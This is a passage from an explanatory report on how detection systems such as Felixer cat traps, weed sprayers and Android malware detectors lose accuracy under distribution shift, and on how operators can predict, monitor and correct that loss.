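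A larger trial of the upgraded device ran for just over a year in 2025 and 2026 in Western Australia's south-west forests. Page, who runs South West NRM, a conservation organisation that supported the trial, says in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that cat activity fell at the trial sites, but researchers are still analysing the data. Page gives no recognition or error rates.

### What happens after the device fires

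At Sturt, Felixers fired nine times at cats wearing satellite collars, and six of the cats died. In two of the other three cases, a mechanical fault delayed the shot, so the gel missed. Pedler and colleagues couldn't identify the fault in the third. A benchmark made of labelled photographs would miss these failures, because it would count a cat as a success once the software recognised it.

People caused failures too. In the main part of the trial, at least 24 of the 190 cats that Felixers fired at survived. In 18 of those cases, staff had not loaded enough gel capsules, so the device made a loud noise but squirted nothing. One collared male that survived this way lived for at least nine more months, often close to Felixers, but none of them photographed him again. Such a cat drops out of the recognition statistics, which cover only animals that walk in front of a device.

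Wayne and colleagues observed some of this avoidance by placing ordinary wildlife cameras on either side of each Felixer. At one site, 10% of 60 cat sightings appeared only on those cameras, because the cats had turned around or walked behind the device. A miss rate based only on the Felixer's own records would have excluded these sightings.

Technical problems that would not show up in tests on a set of photographs also reduced the devices' working time. The three models at Sturt were out of action for 15% to 18% of their available nights on average. Faults included seized triggers and failing solar panels. The ranger whom Reardon-Smith watched levelling the ground in Queensland had also fitted a larger solar panel and battery, because little sunlight got through the trees. He put artificial grass under the device to stop rain from splashing mud onto its sensors.

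How much Felixers reduce cat numbers depends heavily on whether new cats can move in. In Moseby and colleagues' fenced paddock, Felixers killed nearly two thirds of the cats in six weeks. Wayne and colleagues hoped for a reduction of at least 60% in unfenced forest. Across their four trials, the change in cat sightings ranged from a 49% fall to a 4% rise, and sightings fell significantly compared with an area without Felixers in only one trial. The researchers think that cats from neighbouring areas quickly replaced the dead ones. The reduction of "up to 49%" in Page's article is the best of the four results.

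At Sturt, wildlife cameras recorded 19 cats per 100 nights in the area with Felixers and 46 in the area next to it. The difference is large, but the researchers compared only one area with one other, a fence partly enclosed only the area with Felixers, and cats could move between the two. Isolating the cause of a result is harder in real conditions, and repeating the trial over several areas of this size would be expensive.

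The trials also involve a conflict of interest, because John Read, who runs the company that makes Felixers, is an author of four of the six and reviewed the report on a fifth. Pedler and colleagues kept authors with a financial interest out of data collection and analysis. The most damaging result came from the Tasmanian trial, which Read co-authored, and this is some evidence that his involvement did not suppress unfavourable results.

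### Testing a weed-killing machine on new farms

The Felixer trials don't show how much accuracy a weed-killing machine loses when it moves to a new farm, but they do show how to design a test that would measure the loss. The developer has to keep whole farms out of the training data and test the machine on them. As with malware from different years, a random split would overstate the machine's accuracy, because the machine would already have trained on the same soil, crop variety and lighting.

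Researchers should also report the results farm by farm, since an average can hide a failure as serious as the one with the devils. A machine that recognises 95% of weeds on each of nine farms but only 45% on a tenth still averages 90%.

Trials should count crop losses separately because crop plants usually far outnumber weeds. In a field with 100 weeds and 5,000 crop plants, a machine that sprays 90% of the weeds and 1% of the crop will hit 90 weeds and 50 crop plants, so more than a third of the plants it sprays are crop. Researchers should also return to the same fields in later years, because the weeds that survive may be the ones that look most like the crop.

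## Can performance after a change be predicted or guaranteed?

A trial on ten farms measures how a weed-killing machine performs on those farms, but a farmer elsewhere wants to know how it will perform on their own, where the soil, crop variety and weeds may all be different. Some researchers have tried to prove limits on how much worse a detector can get when conditions change. Others have scored many detectors before and after a change and looked for a pattern.

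### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a developer who has plenty of labelled data from one setting but little or none from the setting where the detector will work. Their best-known result is a bound:

error after ≤ error before + ½d + λ

"Error" is the share of cases a rule gets wrong, counting both misses and false alarms. The bound holds for every rule in a chosen class, such as all the rules a given network could learn.

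The quantity d measures how much the two datasets differ. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that it depends on how much pairs of rules from the class disagree. For each pair, the share of cases on which the two rules disagree can differ before and after the shift. The largest such difference for any pair is ½d. The last term, λ, is the error before the shift plus the error after it for the single rule that does best on both datasets together.

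The proof compares the detector with the best single rule, h*. After the shift, the detector can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher than before the shift, when they disagreed only where one of them was wrong. The bound is therefore the sum of h*'s error rate after the shift, both error rates before it, and ½d.

Suppose the machine that could recognise weeds by leaf shape or by colour can learn only those two rules. The rules always agree in training, but later they disagree on every recoloured weed and every plant of the new crop variety, which together make up 30% of the plants, so ½d is 0.30. Shape gives the right answer both before and after the change, so λ is zero. Both rules had zero error in training, so the bound for each is 0 + 0.30 + 0 = 30%. After the change, the colour rule has an error of 30% and the shape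 rule has an error of zero, so the bound is correct for both but can't help anyone choose between them.

A detector can also be useless even when the limit is low. If the error before the shift is 2%, d is 0.2 and λ is 3%, the error afterwards is at most 2% + 10% + 3% = 15%. But if only 10% of the plants are weeds, a machine that misses every weed and spares every crop plant has an error of 10%, which is within the limit. A large shift can also make the limit uninformative, because d can be as large as 2, which would put the limit above 100%.

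The bound is least useful when the meaning of the target changes. Suppose clover makes up 40% of the plants in a field, and a farmer who has always treated it as a weed decides to keep it as ground cover. The photographs look the same, so d is zero, and the machine made no errors before the decision. But any single rule gets each clover plant wrong either before the decision or after it, so λ is 40%. The machine still sprays clover, so it gets 40% of the plants wrong. If the farmer's decision reversed the label of every plant, λ would be 100% and the bound would rule out no error rate.

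A developer who looked only at the first two terms, both zero, would expect no trouble. Finding λ requires correct labels from after the change, and a developer with enough of those can measure the machine's error directly. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) points out that training can reduce the error before the shift or the difference between the datasets, but not λ, which doesn't depend on the rule learned. If λ is large, no rule does well in both settings, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that there is then no hope of finding a good rule for the second setting by training only on the first.

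### What an agent must know to withstand many shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned a causal model to do well after a very wide range of shifts. A causal model describes which variables affect which others and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention as well as which things occur together. For example, brown leaves and weeds may go together, but painting a crop plant brown would not turn it into a weed.

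In their theorem, a shift is an intervention that changes one or more variables in the environment. The agent knows which intervention occurred but can't retrain. If its regret, or shortfall from the best achievable reward, is at most δ after every such shift, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. For small δ, the errors in that model grow in proportion to δ, and when δ is zero the model is exact.

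A simple case illustrates the proof. A sprayer gains one point for each weed it hits and loses one for each crop plant, and it can't see the plants. It should spray if more than half of them are weeds. An observer who doesn't know the weeds' share, p, asks what the sprayer would do if each plant had a probability q of being replaced by a crop plant. The weeds' share would fall to (1 − q)p, and the sprayer should stop spraying when that share reaches one half. If it stops at q = 0.375, the observer can infer that p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The sprayer could not have stopped at the right point without information equivalent to p. Richens and Everitt's algorithm applies the same idea to every variable that affects the reward, including ones the agent can't observe.

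They also ran the algorithm on 1,000 small random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. The reconstructed models became less accurate as the agents' regret increased, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent can cope with every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and with every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as adding a fixed amount to it. At least one intervention must also change the best decision, or the agent could ignore them all. The theorem has exceptions, but only in finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the reward varies but not its average.

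The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the part of the environment that determines its reward. This fits a malware detector that judges one app at a time, but not a weeding machine, because the weeds it misses can set seed. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

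Assuming that the agent knows which shift has occurred makes the theorem stronger, even though this knowledge may look like an unrealistic advantage. An agent that copes without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so the theorem also covers that agent.

The theorem doesn't cover a change of goal, although Richens and Everitt also show that an agent with a causal model could work out the best policy for a new goal if someone specified it. It also doesn't cover changes in how people select the cases, such as an archive that starts collecting apps from different places.

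The theorem shows that the agent's decisions, taken over all the shifts, contain the same information as a causal model. It doesn't show that the agent stores a causal diagram or reasons with one, so "must have learned a causal model" arguably overstates the result. The more serious limitation for an operator is that the theorem applies to an agent already known to be robust. A good score on ordinary test data doesn't establish robustness, so the operator can't use the theorem to conclude that a high-scoring detector has a causal model.

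Observing the agent at work isn't enough to predict its performance after a change either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two internal models that fit the same observed data equally well but would lead the agent to prefer opposite decisions after an intervention.

Being a cat causes an animal's shape, but a learner can't in general tell which causes which from records of shapes and labels alone, however many it has. The theorem therefore implies that, without further assumptions, no training method can turn data from one unchanging setting into a detector that withstands every shift. Richens and Everitt note that unlabelled data from the changed settings can in principle reveal the direction of causation.

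A causal model can be used to predict how well a system will perform after a change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses one to calculate how well a policy would do under a specified shift. When the shift is unknown, the planner tracks the probability of each possible shift as it acts. But someone has to supply the model and describe the shifts that could occur.

### Ten shifts met in deployment

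Because the proofs require information that operators rarely have, many researchers have measured the loss in performance instead. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the shift arises from ordinary use. In some, the test cases come from places absent from the training data, such as new hospitals or new wildlife cameras. In others, the test focuses on a group that was present in the training data but may have been a small minority.

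The scores are out of date because they come from the standard networks of 2020 and 2021. The last column gives the best result from three training methods meant to improve robustness.

| Task | Shift | Score without the shift | Score with the shift | Best robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a photograph (F1) | New wildlife cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Find tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
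| Classify land use from satellite images (accuracy) | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Detect toxic comments (accuracy) | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Complete computer code (accuracy) | New code projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

A lower score in a new place doesn't prove that the shift caused the drop, because the new place may be harder. Koh and colleagues checked this where they could. A network that learned to find heads of wheat in European fields scored 49.6% on North American ones. When the researchers replaced some of its training images with North American ones, it scored 63.3% on the same kind of test. Most or all of the 13.7-point gap therefore came from the mismatch between training and use.

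The WILDS benchmark can't show how often shifts reduce performance, because the researchers chose datasets with large drops. They left out several others in which a real shift made little difference, including one on recognising objects from cars driving in new locations.

### Accuracy on the line

The Ben-David bound limits the gap between a model's scores before and after a shift, but doesn't predict the second score. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that the second score is often quite predictable from the first. They trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and scored each on data from before and after a shift. When they plotted one score against the other, the points often lay close to a straight line.

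The line appears most clearly after a transformation called the probit, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. It converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. This is what a line with a slope of 0.7 through the origin would predict:

| Accuracy before | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72% |
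| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 88% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 95% |

All four classifiers get worse after the shift, but they stay in the same order. The gap between the top two, which score 95% and 99% before the shift, grows from 4 points to about 7.

The line accounted for over 99% of the variation between classifiers on several new versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 98% on satellite images from WILDS. The fit was looser on photographs from wildlife cameras, the closest of these tasks to pest control, where the line accounted for 88% of the variation among networks that had already trained on other photographs and 54% among those that had not.

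Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation in which two classes of data form round clouds of points. A shift moves the clouds' centres closer together, which makes the classes harder for every classifier to separate, and also pushes the clouds in a random direction. If the data have many features, a random push is unlikely to line up with the features that any one classifier uses. The accuracies of different classifiers therefore fall in a regular way, and the slope depends on how much closer the centres have moved compared with the clouds' spread.

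This explanation no longer applies if an opponent studies the classifier before choosing the direction of the push, as a spammer does by adding the words that one filter trusts most. Miller and colleagues show that the relationship can then be far from linear, so the line is a poor guide to performance against targets that react to the detector.

### Where the line breaks

Accuracy before a change can be a poor predictor of accuracy after it, even without an opponent, as the tumour detectors in WILDS show. Networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each type of network over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Altering the training images more heavily, to give the networks practice with varied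 images, reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

A shift that looks simple to a person can still have effects that are hard to predict. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. It accounted for 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

Wrong labels can also break the usual relationship between accuracy before and after a change. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that this happened on satellite images when the data contained a misleading feature and the networks trained until they fitted even the wrongly labelled examples. The relationship held when the labels were clean or when training stopped earlier. Android malware collections contain both misleading features, such as package names, and labels that antivirus engines later revise. A developer who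 trains a detector until it fits every label therefore can't assume that a better test score will mean better performance on later apps.

### What robust training adds

The robust methods that Koh and colleagues tested all use information about where each training case came from, such as which hospital. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the averages and correlations of the network's features. IRM penalises features that would need a different rule in each hospital. Group DRO gives the most weight to whichever hospital or other group the network currently does worst on.

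Ordinary training usually did better. Group DRO gained 14 points over it on toxic comments, where the training data included the test groups, so the method could address the weakness in those groups directly. On wildlife photographs, CORAL gained 1.8 points, but IRM scored 15.1, less than half the score of ordinary training. On the other eight datasets, none of the methods tested beat ordinary training, and some did much worse.

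The Ben-David bound suggests one reason why making features look alike across datasets may not help. Doing so can reduce d, the difference between the datasets, but a small d doesn't help if no single rule is right in all of them.

In a more recent reinforcement learning study, *RobustRLlib* (October 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones in simulated walking, handling, navigation and driving tasks. They applied 220 changes, such as weaker motors or more friction, and sorted them into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level altered gravity by 10% and the most severe by 40%. On their scoring scale, 0 usually corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert or near-best performance.

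Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew. The robust methods did better at every level, but their average lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the most severe. One robust method, domain randomisation, varies the simulated physics during training. On the walking tasks, it varied gravity between 90% and 110% of normal, so the mildest tests were at the edge of the training range and the most severe were far outside it.

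Part of the lead also comes from the learning algorithms that the methods build on. Three methods that train on a generative model of the environment beat the average of the standard methods by 9.8 points. They beat their shared base algorithm by only 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +4.9, so they may have added nothing. The evidence is stronger for methods that train in deliberately altered environments, which beat their own base algorithms by 6.6 points, with an interval from 3.8 to 9.6.

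A method's stated purpose didn't reliably predict its strengths. ATLA-SA was designed for corrupted observations and did best on those, but it also outperformed the other online methods when the researchers altered the robot's actions. When several changes occurred at once, the strongest methods scored less than half as much as normal. A detector that passes separate tests for poor light, a sloping site and a new crop variety could likewise fail when all three occur together.

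The size of a change can also be a misleading guide to how much it will affect performance. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a 2025 robot-control model that works from camera images and written instructions, on fitting a battery into a computer mouse in simulation. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity they tried, but only 33% under the heaviest blur. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, but reduced performance by almost nothing.

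Even when a system's success rate on its main task holds up under change, the system can also cause harm that the rate doesn't measure. In a test where a robot arm opened a drawer, two methods each succeeded about 99.6% of the time. One kept the strain on the arm's joints within a set limit in 84% of attempts, and the other never did. For a machine that sprays or poisons, the comparable harm comes from false alarms, so the operator has to test for them separately under each change.

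These researchers froze the policies before testing, so the scores don't cover robots that correct themselves during a task.

### More data or more varied data?

Collecting more data of the same kind helps, but only to a degree. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs. Those trained on more data were more accurate both before and after the shift, but the two accuracies kept the same linear relationship. On this evidence, an extra thousand pictures from the same cameras would improve a detector on both old and new cameras, but wouldn't make it more accurate on new cameras than its accuracy on the old ones would predict.

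Training first on data from elsewhere can change which line a network follows. Networks that had first trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, did better on both old and new data than networks that started from scratch. They still followed the original line on CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but followed a different one on wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helped with new camera positions. That variety would be less useful for satellite images, which are always taken from above. If they are right, the effect of extra data depends on whether the data vary in the same way as the conditions the detector will meet.

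Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues tested a similar idea on agents that plan in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (August 2026). Each agent had a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after a given action. The agent tried many action sequences in this model and carried out the one that seemed to end closest to the goal. In the main task, it had to push a T-shaped block into a set position.

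Two of the three world models used features from DINO, a family of image networks already trained on other pictures. One of these models divided the scene into objects, and the other kept it as a grid of patches. The third, LeWM, learned its own features from recordings of the task. All the recordings showed the same colours, sizes and shapes, and the researchers then changed one of these properties at a time.

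When the researchers recoloured the objects, the object-based model succeeded most often, the patch-based model got moderately worse, and LeWM's success rate collapsed. Changing the background colour hurt the performance of all three, LeWM's the most. Every model failed when they changed the objects' shapes, for example by replacing the T with an L or a square.

Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute the failures to physics, because a block with a different shape moves differently when pushed. The pretrained features may help a model recognise that a red T and a grey T are the same object, but the recordings contained no information about how an L moves. This fits Richens and Everitt's argument that an agent can't learn a causal link that can't be inferred from its training data. The failures don't imply that a detector would miss a weed with a new leaf shape, since recognising a plant doesn't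 require predicting how it moves.

In a second task, with a robot arm and a cube, the two models with pretrained features stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. This was an easier test, because the researchers didn't change the cube's shape and random actions succeeded 48% of the time. The models differed in other ways besides their features, but Nazirjonov and colleagues think the pretrained features were probably the main reason two of them tolerated changes of appearance.

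### What a good test score tells an operator

A good score on held-out data is evidence that a system will do well on future cases of the same kind. The LAMDA malware detector with an F1 of 97.5% on apps from its training years was good at classifying such apps, and its later decline doesn't mean the test was faulty. The operator needs a separate reason to believe that next year's cases will be similar.

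The score can also help an operator choose between detectors. If researchers have found a clear line for the same task and a similar shift, the detector with the higher score is probably better. Without such evidence, a small difference in scores means little, because the tumour detectors with equal scores ranged from nearly perfect to useless at a new hospital.

Predicting an actual level of performance requires labelled cases from after a shift. Suppose a company has two older detectors that scored 80% and 90% before a shift and 72% and 82% after it. These points lie on the line in the table above, so a new detector that scores 95% on the old data should score about 88% on the new data. The estimate is reasonable if the new detector resembles the old ones, but two points are weak evidence for a line, and next year's shift may have a different slope. The estimate also covers only overall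 accuracy, which can stay high while a detector misses most of a rare target.

The operator of a device that kills should therefore ask for its miss rate and false-alarm rate under each change likely at the site, and under likely combinations of changes. Robust training and varied data are reasons to expect a smaller drop in performance, especially when the training included changes of the same type, but they can't replace a test on the changed cases. If the target reacts to the detector, or someone changes what counts as a target, even a perfect score on the old cases gives no assurance about the new ones.

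## How can operators notice the change and retrain the system?

The operator of a detector sees its alarms, but a missed target doesn't produce one. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 apps a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. This is what would happen at the error rates that Haque and colleagues measured for LightGBM, first on apps from its training years and then on apps from 2018–2025:

| Apps per day | At the start | Years later |
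|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 983 | 359 |
| Malware missed | 17 | 641 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 242 | 117 |
| Total alarms | 1,225 | 476 |

The detector eventually misses most of the malware, but it appears to have improved when judged by the figures an operator can easily collect. Alarms have fallen by 61%, and half as many users have a false alarm to report. About 75% of the alarms are correct, down from 80% at the start.

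Alarms would also drop if the system were successfully removing its targets. If a group of Felixers fires at fewer cats this year than last, there may be fewer cats, or more of them may be getting past the devices.

Any malware the detector misses is among the apps it cleared, so somebody has to check some of those. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach the Google Play store and that an average company can review about 80 a day by hand. If reviewers checked 80 randomly chosen cleared apps a day, they would find a malicious one about every six days at the start and about five a day later. If only 1% of apps were malicious, they would find one about every ten weeks at the start and about four a week later.

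A random check works no matter how the malware has changed, but this check would take all the reviewers' time. Operators therefore also use automatic monitors, which don't need labels.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A simple monitor compares how often each feature occurs now with how often it occurred in training. Haque and colleagues did this with a measure called the Jeffreys divergence. For a yes-or-no feature that is present in a share p of the old cases and a share q of the new ones, it is

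J = (p − q) × ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

J is zero if the two shares are equal. It is 0.004 if a permission's share rises from 10% of apps to 12%, and 0.27 if it rises from 10% to 30%. The operator can set an alarm at a level that ordinary week-to-week variation seldom reaches.

This method can detect covariate shift. It can usually detect label shift too, because when targets become more common, so do their features, but it can't tell the two apart. It also works on averages, so a new kind of target that accounts for one case in a thousand will barely affect the result.

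Comparing one feature at a time can miss a change in how features combine. In the weed example, leaf shape and colour agreed on every plant in training. Suppose a tenth of the plants in the field are now weeds in a new colour, and another tenth are crop plants in the weed's old colour. The old colour and the weed's leaf shape are each just as common as before, but a fifth of the plants have a combination that never occurred in training. Tracking pairs of features would reveal this. However, LAMDA's 4,561 features form more than 10 million pairs, many of which will change by chance.

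A large change in the inputs isn't always harmful. In LAMDA, the features grew less and less like those of the training years, but the detectors' F1 scores partly recovered in 2019–2022. In *ALPHA*, a paper from the 2026 ASIA CCS security conference, Han, Wang and colleagues trained detectors on two-month blocks of apps, tested them on later blocks, and measured the drift between blocks in several ways. The rank correlation between drift and F1 was between −0.52 and −0.62, where −1 would mean more drift always went with a lower score. They calculated the drift using the correct labels, which an operator wouldn't have. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to label some cases, but it can't show by itself that the detector has got worse.

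### Confidence thresholds

Most detectors produce a score as well as a verdict, so an operator can send cases with doubtful scores to a person. In training, the weed-killing machine's rule gave every plant a score of +1 or −1. The weed in a new colour scored −0.4, and the crop plant in the weed's old colour scored +0.4. If the machine had referred every plant scoring between −0.5 and +0.5 to the farmer, it would have avoided both mistakes.

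If training had given shape a weight of 0.05 and colour 0.95, the same two plants would have scored −0.9 and +0.9, and the machine would have acted on both scores. A confidence threshold helps when a detector relies on several features that now point to different answers. It helps less the more the detector relies on a single shortcut, because its wrong answers then get higher confidence scores.

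The US Air Force had a similar problem with an experimental program for recognising missiles. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the test. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the training data.

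Simpson didn't say how many images the test used or exactly what the 90% measured. If it was the program's average confidence, a threshold of 80% could have let most of the errors through.

### Comparing a case with others of its class

A detector can also check whether a case is typical of the class it has predicted. Yang, Lie and Papernot describe two such monitors for malware, Transcend and its successor Transcendent, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Both use conformal evaluation, which gives each new case a p-value for every class. The p-value is the share of past cases in that class that are at least as unusual for the class as the new case. If 6 of a farmer's 200 past weeds are at least as unusual for a weed as a new plant is, the new plant's p-value as a weed is 6/200, or 3%.

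The monitor combines the p-values into two numbers:

credibility = p-value for the predicted class

confidence = 1 − highest p-value for any other class

Here are three plants that the machine has classed as weeds:

| Plant | p-value as weed (credibility) | p-value as crop | Confidence | Credibility × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weed | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Between weed and crop | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
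| Unlike either | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The last plant has the highest confidence, but only because it resembles a crop plant even less than it resembles a weed. Its low credibility shows that it resembles neither closely. An operator who referred plants with a low product of confidence and credibility to a person would refer this one first.

If nothing has changed, p-values for the correct class are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so rejecting every case with credibility below 5% would reject about 5% of ordinary cases. At 10,000 apps a day, that is about 500, six times as many as the reviewers could handle. A rejection rate that climbs well above 5% also suggests drift.

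The results depend on how the monitor measures a case's difference from the training data. The version of Transcendent that Yang and colleagues describe uses the distance from the boundary between the classes. An app far on the harmless side therefore counts as a typical harmless app, even if it resembles nothing in the training data. Another monitor, CADE, would flag that app. It trains a network to place cases of the same class close together, then flags any new case far from the centre of every class.

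CADE isn't reliable on all data, though. In Haque and colleagues' tests, its F1 score was 89% on API Graph, the older collection with less drift, but 44% on LAMDA, where it missed 47% of malware and flagged 17% of harmless apps.

Even a perfect measure of dissimilarity couldn't use information that the sensors don't record. If lasers are the only sensors, the system could easily classify a Tasmanian devil with a cat's height and stride as a cat.

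### Which shifts each monitor can detect

| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift with unchanged inputs | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing feature frequencies | Usually | Usually | No | If it is common |
| Confidence threshold | If cases fall near the boundary | No | No | If cases fall near the boundary |
| Conformal evaluation | If cases look unusual for their class | No | No | If it looks unlike the known classes |
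| Labelling a random sample | If it causes errors | Yes | Yes | If it is common |

Confidence thresholds and conformal evaluation check cases one at a time, so they can't detect label shift, in which each case looks the same as before.

All three automatic methods fail under concept shift if the inputs stay the same, as they did when the farmer decided to keep clover as ground cover.

New classes are easier to detect if they look different from the training data. Han and colleagues built a deliberately difficult test in which at least 20% of each year's apps came from malware families that were absent from training. Their monitor flagged apps in parts of the feature space with few training apps. Every year, the share it flagged was 32 to 48 percentage points higher for apps from the new families than for other apps. It also flagged many apps from known families, because malware can vary widely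 within a family.

### Choosing which cases to label

Once an operator suspects a change, people have to label some of the new cases. Active learning means choosing those cases so that a small number of labels helps most. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases whose predicted probability of being malware is closest to 50%. Like a confidence threshold, it misses the cases that the model confidently misclassifies.

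Han and colleagues' method, also called ALPHA, responds to three kinds of change separately:

1. It finds apps that are unlike the training data, groups similar ones together, and requests a label for one representative of each group. This is meant to catch new families.
2. It requests labels for apps on which slightly different versions of the detector would disagree. If a share q of those versions would call an app malware, two versions picked at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half. This is meant to catch new variants of known families.
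3. It gives more weight to old training apps that closely resemble many of the new ones, which takes no extra labels. This adjusts for families that have become more or less common.

They compared it with uncertainty sampling on AndroZoo apps from 2019–2021, retraining the detector every month. These are the results with Drebin's features:

| Labels per month | F1, uncertainty sampling | F1, ALPHA | Miss rate, uncertainty sampling | Miss rate, ALPHA |
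|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.6% | 64.6% | 59.0% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 56.4% | 69.3% | 54.9% | 40.1% |
| 200 | 57.6% | 67.9% | 53.5% | 42.8% |
| 400 | 59.9% | 69.2% | 51.3% | 39.3% |

Han and colleagues report this as a 15.4% to 22.8% improvement in F1, which is a relative gain equal to 9 to 13 percentage points. ALPHA did better with 50 labels a month than uncertainty sampling with 400, so choosing carefully what to label can save reviewers a lot of time.

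The gains were much smaller in other conditions. When the detector used features that a neural network had learned, ALPHA led by 1.6 points with 50 labels and had no lead with 400. On API Graph, uncertainty sampling was often slightly better than ALPHA. Even in ALPHA's best conditions in the table, the detector missed 39% of malware.

One of Han and colleagues' examples shows how a single label can correct several mistakes. Two apps from the lockscreen malware family differed in one feature, a command that starts the phone's media player. Less than 1% of training apps with that command were malicious, and the detector classed the lockscreen app that used it as harmless. ALPHA selected the other app for labelling. After retraining on that label, the detector classed both correctly.

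Active learning selects unusual cases, so they can't be used to estimate the overall miss rate. An operator who labels only these cases will have a better detector but won't know how good it is, which is a reason to reserve some of the labelling budget for a random sample.

### Wrong labels and late labels

A wrong label does more damage when an operator labels only a few cases. ALPHA, for example, uses one app to represent a whole group, so a mistake about that app can make the detector misclassify all the similar ones. Han and colleagues name label errors as a limitation of their method.

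Stricter labelling reduces errors but leaves fewer examples. Haque and colleagues calculate that requiring ten antivirus engines to flag an app, instead of four, would have removed 58% of LAMDA's malware. They also made ten versions of the collection, each containing only the malware flagged by a particular number of engines, from 4 to 13. The detectors' scores fell steeply over time in every version, so doubtful labels probably aren't the main cause of the decay.

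The old detector stays in use while an operator waits for antivirus verdicts to settle. At the later rates in the example above, it would miss about 19,000 malicious apps in a month. An operator can avoid some of these misses by retraining on early labels and correcting them as verdicts change, if the old cases and their labels are still available.

### Learning when to defer

Confidence thresholds and conformal evaluation are additions to a finished detector. McFadden and colleagues instead trained a detector to choose between three actions: call an app malware, call it harmless, or defer to a person. Their system, DRMD, uses reinforcement learning, and each app is a separate one-step task. These are its rewards for an app from two months after the start of the training data, if deferring has no extra cost:

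| True class | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Defers, but would have been right | Defers, and would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | +10 | −10 | −100 | +1 |
| Harmless | +1 | −1 | −10 | +0.1 |

Malware counts ten times as much as benign apps because only about a tenth of the apps are malicious. The rewards also grow with an app's date, so recent apps matter more. By month 12, the rewards are six times as large.

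Under these rewards, an agent that had learned them perfectly would never defer, because switching to the opposite verdict always scores better. When the agent would have been wrong about a malicious app, deferring scores +1 and switching scores +10. When it would have been right, deferring scores −100 and switching scores −10. Yet the real agent did defer, and it stopped entirely when McFadden and colleagues removed the special rewards for deferring. The rewards evidently work in practice, but this arithmetic doesn't explain why.

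McFadden and colleagues scored detectors by area under time, or AUT, which averages F1 over the whole test period:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ (F1 in month k + F1 in month k + 1) / 2

where N is the number of months and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A detector with monthly F1 scores of 90, 80 and 60 has an AUT of (85 + 70) / 2 = 77.5.

McFadden and colleagues report in the 2026 AAAI version that DRMD raised AUT by an average of 8.66 points when it could only classify and 10.90 points when it could also defer. Deferring raises a detector's score even if its verdicts don't improve, because the difficult cases go to people. To make the comparison fair, the 2025 version let the standard detectors defer as many apps as DRMD did.

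The results behind these averages vary widely. The 2025 version tested two collections of apps, each with two sets of features, for four combinations in all. Without updates or deferrals, DRMD's score ranged from 3.7 points below the best standard detector to 10.5 points above it. When every detector retrained on 400 new labels a month, DRMD was 8.2 points behind on one of the four combinations.

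The number of deferrals also varied with the feature set. On apps from 2021–2023, DRMD deferred about 50 to 80 of about 4,400 apps a month (roughly 1% to 2%) with a detailed set of features and about 650 (roughly 15%) with a much smaller set. At 10,000 apps a day, even a 1% rate would mean 100 deferrals, more than the 80 that reviewers could handle.

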